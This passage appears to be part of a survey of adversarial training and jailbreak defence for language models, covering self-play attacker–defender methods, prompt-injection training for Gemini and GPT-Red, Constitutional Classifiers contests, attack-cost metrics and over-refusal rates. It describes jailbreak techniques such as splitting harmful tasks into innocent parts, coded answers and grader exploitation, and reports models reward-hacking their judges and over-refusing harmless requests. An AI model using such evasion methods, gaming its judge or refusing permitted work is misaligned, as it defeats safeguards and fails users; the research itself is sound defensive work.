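Liu and colleagues proved that if such a game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. Suppose the defender gets a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a refusal. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would always get −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

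In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge. The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, or that a model at equilibrium is useful. If the best answer to some request is a refusal, an attacker that always sends that request and a defender that refuses everything are also in equilibrium. Training includes harmless requests to prevent this outcome.

They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B. Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks reduced this to 51.4%, and self-play to 27.2%. But both kinds of training made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Adding examples of the model's own earlier answers restored this ability but raised the attack success rate after self-play to 37.2%. This final version also cut the success rate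 of the PAIR attack from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack that unfolds over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 76% before training.

### Separate models and swapped rewards

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to both the shared model and the zero-sum rewards. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender. Sharing parameters may also teach the attacker to refuse. The safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so they started its attacker from a version of the model with the refusals removed.

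Their objection to zero-sum rewards is that the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their method, AdvGame, instead swaps the two goals:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Redirect the user to safe information | Make the defender comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Make the defender redirect the user |

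The attacker now gets no reward for gibberish and has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A rewritten request that changes the original's meaning can never score higher than one that preserves it.

The judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one, since language models are better at choosing between two answers than at assigning consistent numbers. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, then uses those answers to decide which version was the better attack. Training raises the probability of each winner relative to the loser. Both models generate their text using running averages of their weights, which makes training more stable.

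Paulus and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates on three fixed sets of jailbreak prompts.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and individual scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
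| AdvGame, judge scores answers individually | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, and the main changes are separate models and swapped rewards. It did better on all three sets, but it also used a much larger judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Comparing answers in pairs and averaging the weights also had large effects.

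AdvGame kept most of its benefit on WildJailbreak without training the attacker to succeed. The full method lowered the attack success rate by 61 points, compared with 53 points when the attacker learned only to write in the right format. Even an attacker that isn't trained to succeed rewrites requests in ways that are useful for training the defender. Training it to succeed still roughly halved the remaining failures, from 16.6% to 8.5%.

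AdvGame produced a more useful model than the older method of Sheshadri and colleagues, which uses embedding and activation attacks. It answered 88% of one set of harmless requests, compared with 62% for the older method, though the two were tested on slightly different versions of Llama. They were about equally robust on HarmBench, at 7.4% for AdvGame and 7.0% for the older method, but 42% of the DAN prompts succeeded against AdvGame and none succeeded against the older method.

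### Starting with a strong attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues also used separate models, but trained the attacker on its own first. Otherwise, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The two models then took turns, each getting ten updates while the other stayed fixed. In the main run, both models' rewards fluctuated but settled after about 500 steps, unlike in the spam filter simulation that never converged.

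Their judge gives the defender's answer three marks from 0 to 10: $a$ for addressing the harmful request, $c$ for harmful content and $d$ for detail. The attack's reward is

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

and the defender receives $1-\mathcal{A}$. An answer marked 9, 8 and 6 gives the attacker 0.63. Multiplying by $a$ means that the attacker gains nothing if the answer is off the subject. However, a detailed, relevant and entirely harmless answer marked 9, 0 and 8 still gives it 0.36, so the defender loses reward for saying something safe and informative.

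A separate score measures whether the attack is coherent, follows its assigned strategy and keeps to the original request. Training standardizes each kind of score before combining them, so that none dominates. The defender also sees harmless requests, which the attacker never rewrites, and earns a reward for answering them well.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, a larger attacker produced a more robust model that refused more often:

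| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared these results with figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame copied from Paulus and colleagues. The comparison is unreliable because the two groups measured different rates even for the original model, such as 85.9% and 69.6% on WildJailbreak. The same problem affects the over-refusal results. On another set of harmless requests, the original model answered 95.6% in the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues and 82.4% in the one by Paulus and colleagues. After training, Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender answered 95.6% and AdvGame's answered 81.2%, so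 neither method changed the rate much.

### Best responses and likely attacks

All three designs reward the attacker for causing the failures that developers want to find. A person seeking harmful information gains nothing when a model refuses someone else's harmless question, just as most spammers gain nothing when a filter blocks legitimate mail. But Self-RedTeam and AdvGame reward the attacker for causing such refusals because training on these examples reduces over-refusal.

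Even with the right reward, a learned attacker may not find the best response. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which keeps the attacks readable. Paulus and colleagues derive the attacker that would be ideal under this penalty. If $\rho_0(x\mid s)$ is the starting model's probability of rewriting request $s$ as $x$, $R(x)$ is the expected reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then

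$$\rho^*(x\mid s)\ \propto\ \rho_0(x\mid s)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and there are two possible attacks, a common one with a reward of 0.5 and a rare one with a reward of 0.9. If the starting model chooses the rare attack 1% of the time, the ideal attacker chooses it 36% of the time. If the starting model chooses it 0.01% of the time, the ideal attacker chooses it only 0.5% of the time. The penalty works like an attack cost that is high for unusual text, although a real attacker could send unusual text at no cost. The formula gives a best response only as β approaches zero.

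In practice, the limit is tighter because the attacker learns only from attacks it happens to try. Removing the attacking model's refusals doesn't solve this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an uncensored 8-billion-parameter model succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 14% of HarmBench requests with a single message. Their trained 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 79.5%, up from 33% before training.

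In AdvGame's experiments, some other attacks beat the learned one. The learned attacker, with ten attempts per request, succeeded 11.3% of the time against the Qwen defender from the same training run, while GCG, which produces unreadable strings, succeeded 25.3% of the time. This gap is unsurprising because AdvGame deliberately trains only on readable attacks. But TAP, in which a language model repeatedly refines readable prompts, also beat the learned attacker on Llama, succeeding 12.8% of the time compared with 9.7%. The learned attacker's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

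### An attacker with one style

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker came to frame nearly every request in the same kind of way. This can still be a best response, because an attacker gains nothing by switching from a trick that always works against a fixed defender. But developers need variety in the attacks to train a defender that resists more than one trick. A lack of variety also weakens the attacker once the defender adapts, because by then the attacker may almost never try anything else.

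They tried to restore variety by rewarding the attacker for less predictable wording. Its attacks became somewhat more varied, though mostly in superficial ways, and their success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second method kept the wording unpredictable without reducing success, but the attacker's strategy stayed as narrow as before. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly. They also suspect that the lack of variety in the training attacks explains why their defender still failed on about a quarter of the DAN prompts.

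Training the defender too may widen the attacker's range of tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same one of 35 listed tactics. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, because once the defender learned to resist one, the attacker had to find another. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured variety only against a fixed defender, so their figures don't show how much joint training would have widened the range.

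### Judges that make mistakes

The attacker and defender both learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even where its scores are wrong, so Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add simple rules. One gives the attacker no reward for a prompt that looks like an answer to the harmful request, a common failure in longer conversations. Another gives the defender no reward for switching to a non-Latin script when the request is in English, because the switch could make the judge's scores less accurate.

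In AdvGame, the attacker and defender both appeared to do better when the judge scored answers one at a time. But on separate tests, HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, up from 4.7%. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking in both cases, although rewards from different judges are not directly comparable.

Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by changing the judge. Models trained with a judge from another developer still improved when the original judge tested them, and attacks also succeeded less often when two further judges scored them. These results make it unlikely that the defender had just learned one judge's quirks, but they don't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

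### Retraining deployed models

Google and OpenAI have both used automated attacks to train models they released. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes automated red-teaming as a game between populations of attackers and the model. The attackers look for unhelpful answers as well as policy violations, and Google uses the results to build new tests and training data quickly.

Both companies have also applied the approach to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The instructions might tell the agent to send private data to a stranger. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks on a model and collected thousands that worked. They then added a warning to the prompt, kept the answers that ignored the attack and completed the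 user's task, and trained the model to answer that way without the warning. They also used reinforcement learning.

The table compares Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5, which had this training. Researchers designed new attacks against each version to extract a passport number. The training data included attacks that misused the email tool, but none that misused the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
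|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, with no noticeable loss of general ability. The largest reductions were against beam search, which builds strings of random tokens. TAP, which writes ordinary language, remained highly effective on the calendar tool. Adding the warning back to the prompt reduced TAP's success rate there to 6.2%.

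Testing Gemini 2.5 on old attacks would have made it look much more resistant than it did against new ones. A set of attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The new attacks still came from the same algorithms that had supplied the training data, so they don't show how well the model would resist a different method.

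*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model as well as the defenders. The attacker trains against a varied population of defenders, so it learns to probe each one for weaknesses. It can test an attack on the defender, study the response and revise the attack, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer sent test messages, but only the final version counts. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing to work.

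Prompt injection makes some of the earlier problems easier. A program can often check whether an agent ran a forbidden command or sent data to the wrong address, so there is less need for a judge's opinion. It is also clearer which changes an attacker is allowed to make. GPT-Red may alter one tool's response or a limited set of unprotected files, and an attack that breaks these rules receives no reward. But Shi and colleagues found that such exact goals can make learning harder, because it is hard to tell which failed attacks came close to succeeding.

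GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human participants did in scenarios from a public red-teaming contest, and it found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI used it or its precursors to train each production model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's most robust model to prompt injection at the time. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as far from solved. Their threat model also leaves out an attacker who controls several of the web pages an agent reads during one task.

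## Harm, payoff and attack cost when the input is free text

A program can often check whether a prompt injection attack worked, but none can check whether answering a stranger's question will lead to harm. Dalvi and colleagues could list the words a spammer might change, train on messages that people had already labeled, and assign a numerical value to a delivered message. A developer who wants a language model to refuse harmful requests has no rule for which rewordings keep a request's meaning, no agreed way to label answers as harmful, and usually no estimate of what an answer is worth to an attacker.

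Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the field's new problems are less clearly defined than its old ones, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Even the old task of making models robust to small changes in each pixel, which they call a toy problem, remains largely unsolved. A defense's side effects have also become harder to measure, because a language model has to stay good at everything people use it for, whereas an image classifier only has to preserve its accuracy.

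### Rewordings that change the question

No numerical limit on changes to a text ensures that its meaning stays the same. This mattered in a contest run by the AI company Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which offered up to $15,000 for a way past filters that guarded a language model. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests in a subject area. Each jailbreak was tested on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A second language model graded each answer against a checklist of details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score.

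The most successful participants mostly succeeded by exploiting the checklist rather than by getting past the filters. Some reworded a question until it was about a harmless related subject. Others got very long answers that happened to contain many of the listed details. When the researchers gave a sample of the contest's prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced an answer that counted. They think the rate was this low because participants had changed what the questions meant.

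A developer who treats all such rewordings as attacks will train the model to refuse innocent questions. A similar problem occurs with images of digits if the permitted set allows a 6 to be rotated into a 9, which makes its label wrong. A narrower set would leave out some rewordings that keep the harmful meaning.

### Harm that the text does not reveal

The correct label for a picture of a dog is "dog" no matter who submits it. In spam filtering, the person reading the message suffers from a mistake and can report it. With a language model, the person reading a harmful answer may be the attacker, and the victim never sees the conversation.

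A company's administrator and an intruder with a stolen copy of the company's password database could both ask, "How can I tell whether the passwords in this database are easy to crack?" A harm label $h(x,y)$ that depends only on the request and the answer is the same for both. The intruder doesn't need to reword the question, so the attack cost is zero, and training against the worst rewording doesn't help. If one in 1,000 people who ask is an intruder, refusing blocks 999 legitimate users for each attacker it stops. That might be justified for a question about nerve agents but not for one about passwords. The developer can do better only with information from outside the text, such as proof of who the user is.

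An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Someone planning invoice fraud could ask for a standard payment reminder, then for an explanation of how companies approve invoices, and later for corrections to a short email. Each answer has a harm label of 0, so none counts as a failure in the training objective, even though together they help with the fraud.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures this kind of attack by its uplift. The attacker has a weak model that refuses nothing and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. For a set of harmful tasks $T$,

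$$\text{uplift}(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share completed with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can do 90% of the tasks, the strong one can add at most 10 points, however badly guarded it is. The tasks in such a test therefore have to be hard. Uplift also gives a better answer to whether the strong model did harm than a label on any single reply, but measuring it requires running whole projects instead of grading one answer.

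### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, think researchers should work on parts of the problem where it is clear what counts as success. Currently, any ambiguity about what counts as harmful also makes it unclear whether a model has resisted an attack. They also want less emphasis on breaking companies' private models, because other researchers can't reproduce those results.

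*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a problem. In one of its tasks, a model decides whether two passwords in a prompt are identical, and the attacker may only add text at the end. The added text can't change the right answer, so no judge is needed. Another task is spam filtering. However, a defence that does well on passwords can still fail on requests whose meaning is disputed. Tests on companies' own systems examine the real problem but are harder to repeat. Both kinds of study increasingly measure attack cost, which is easier to agree on than harm.

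### Hours, operations and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures how long experts take to jailbreak a model. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has examined. But in tests of two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The experts could use a publicly known technique on the earlier system but had to invent their own for the later one.

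This is clear progress on one well-defined measure, and it counts against the bleakest reading of Rando and colleagues' title. But the progress is narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. The institute found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and found that the effort a company put into safeguards mattered much more.

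Computation is easier to compare than experts' time. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrowed the work factor from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system. They measured the average number of arithmetic operations an attacker had used per request when half the requests had succeeded. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

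| Parameters | Gradient search (GCG) | Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

An attacker who can choose will use the templates, so the relevant number for the largest model is 22.8, not 399.7. Dalvi and colleagues used the same reasoning when they computed the cheapest disguise. Most of the twentyfold rise for GCG comes from model size rather than better resistance. Each step runs the target model more than a hundred times, and a model 14 times as large takes about 14 times as much computation to run.

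Even 400 trillion operations take one data-centre processor only a few seconds. The figures are useful for ranking attacks and models, but so little computation would not deter an attacker. The figures also vary within a model by type of harm. In a safety-trained version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, templates needed about five times as much computation to get help with harassment as with cybercrime. Safety training also made this model easier to break with GCG, whose success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%.

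FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) expresses attack cost in money. It models an attacker who searches a pool of possible jailbreaks for a reusable one. The attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and runs a longer test only if at least half succeed. Suppose one candidate in 100 works, each query costs 5 cents and the longer test takes 100 queries. Screening 100 candidates costs $40 and confirming the working one costs $5, while giving every candidate the longer test would cost $500. If a better defence made working jailbreaks ten times rarer, the cost with screening would rise from $45 to about $405.

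In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported results for four leading models of the time. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. An attacker with no reason to prefer one model would choose the cheapest to break, so the stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol protect the public less than they protect the models themselves.

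### Whether defence keeps up with attack

When attacks require less computation, defenders can respond by training more. Howe and colleagues tested this on spam filters built from Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They trained the filters against GCG, then measured how much computation the attacker needed to succeed on 2% of messages. If the defender uses an amount of computation $D$, the attacker's requirement grows roughly as $D^s$. With an exponent of 1, the attacker's requirement would grow in proportion to the defender's computation. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defender's computation would only double the attacker's requirement.

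The exponent was below 1 for every size of model, so the attacker gained whenever both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think the defender might eventually win if the trend continues. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) later used the same spam data and set a target of at most 10% of attacks succeeding. Larger models reached it with less defensive computation relative to the amount used in their original training. This is consistent with the earlier finding that larger models need more total computation for adversarial training, since their original training also uses much more. No model reached the target when the simulated attacker in training only added random tokens.

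These comparisons omit one advantage for the defender, who trains once, while the simulated attacker searches again for every message. The defender loses this advantage if a single search produces an attack that works on any message.

### Who gives up, and for how long

Under the payoff rule of the 2004 filter, a safeguard that makes an attack take 7 hours has no effect on someone willing to spend a month. How much it helps depends on how many attackers would give up before then.

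Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn this into a calculation. They use the time that a person would be willing to spend in place of a known payoff, and ask experts to estimate how it varies among potential attackers. Let $Q$ be the number of requests that a novice makes per day with an unguarded model, and $E(r)$ the extra time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. Work that used to take $r/Q$ days now takes longer, so the chances of success before and after are related by

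$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

Suppose a project needs 60 requests, which takes 20 days at 3 requests a day, and evading the safeguards adds 25 days. Of 100 people who might try, 50 would give up within 20 days anyway, 30 would last between 20 and 45 days, and 20 would last longer. The safeguards stop the 30 and delay the last 20 by 25 days.

If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak, $E(r)$ falls to almost nothing and the 30 can succeed again. If an expert spent 7 hours finding an attack and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. The 10-minute test in the institute's report shows the same effect, since somebody else had already found the technique. Attacks can also transfer between models. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized attacks on a model with half a billion parameters and used them on one with 8 billion, where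 15% of the requests succeeded. More computation on the small model did not raise that rate much.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay, and make daily updates against newly discovered attacks. In one simulation, with made-up but plausible inputs, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who responded within a month would be in time. But this works only for harms that require an attacker to ask questions for weeks. If a few answers are enough, the harm may occur before the developer responds, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

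### Putting the filter back

Refusal training uses the same model to answer requests and to judge them. Constitutional Classifiers return to the older arrangement of a separate filter. The original version had one classifier that checked the user's input and another that checked the model's answer as it was generated and could stop it at any word.

The "constitution" is a written list of what to allow and what to block. The chemistry version allows explaining high-school chemistry but not buying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for each category, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. The list sets the labels for one narrow subject, and the altered conversations substitute for a defined set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. Neither solves the general problem, but both give the classifiers something definite to learn.

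In the contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking the first version of the filters. They knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had counted, so they could adapt their attacks. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the filters also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for commercial use. A retrained version, with a longer list of allowed subjects, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and cost 23.7% more to run. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Contest participants had not attacked this version.

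Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how people later got past the two-classifier design. Some attacks scattered a request through a long, harmless document. Others had the model answer in a coded form that made no sense without the question. These disguises made the model's answers worse. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attack scores suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce answer quality less.

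The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To save money, later versions sent only suspicious conversations to it. The final version first screens every conversation with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed, so the first stage is once again a linear classifier. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail.

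| System | Running cost, first row = 100 | High-risk attacks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is clearly large, but the gain in security is less certain. At the third system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the first system's rate, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The contests also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with much effort and automated tools.

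### False positives in mail and in conversation

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073%. Both 0.05% and 0.073% are close to the error rate of a 2004 naive Bayes spam filter, which blocked 2 of the 2,412 legitimate messages in Ling-Spam (0.08%) when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was mildest.

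Graham considered a blocked legitimate message about ten times as bad as a delivered spam. For weapons, though, a missed attack is far worse than a refused student. If it is 1,000 times as bad, refusal is justified once the log odds of an attack exceed −6.9. Real attempts are rare. If they make up one conversation in 100,000, the log odds start at −11.5, and the text has to add 4.6 to reach the threshold. That means an attacker must be 100 times as likely as anyone else to write it. Graham's filter started from even odds, so a ratio of 9 was enough.

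The rarity of real attempts also means that most refusals can fall on people who meant no harm. A refusal rate of 0.05% blocks 500 out of a million conversations. Under the same assumption, at most 10 of those are real attempts, so at least 98% of the refusals are mistaken. By contrast, naive Bayes caught 387 spam messages and made 2 mistakes.

These refusals are unevenly spread, so the average over all traffic understates the rate for some subjects. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase for questions about chemistry. If every refusal in that 0.05% came from the 1% of conversations closest to the forbidden subjects, one in twenty of those conversations would be refused. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to block work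 in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same question can be useful for medicine or for making a weapon, and the text alone doesn't show which purpose the user has.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

A month earlier, Anthropic had added a classifier to the same model after a jailbreak that prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Like the 2004 filter, the classifier responds to an attack on the old system, and the figure is little help in predicting what attackers will try next. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues in which attacks tailored to each of 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported almost no successful attacks. The thirteen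 image defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 had failed in much the same way.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. It concluded that filters which judge one interaction at a time are difficult to defend against this method, and recommended looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Such monitoring might also catch a harmful project split into innocent-looking questions, or a long series of trial messages like those of Lowd and Meek's spammer. Attackers could spread their questions over several accounts, so Clymer and colleagues include the time lost to bans and the difficulty of opening new accounts under identity checks in the attack cost.
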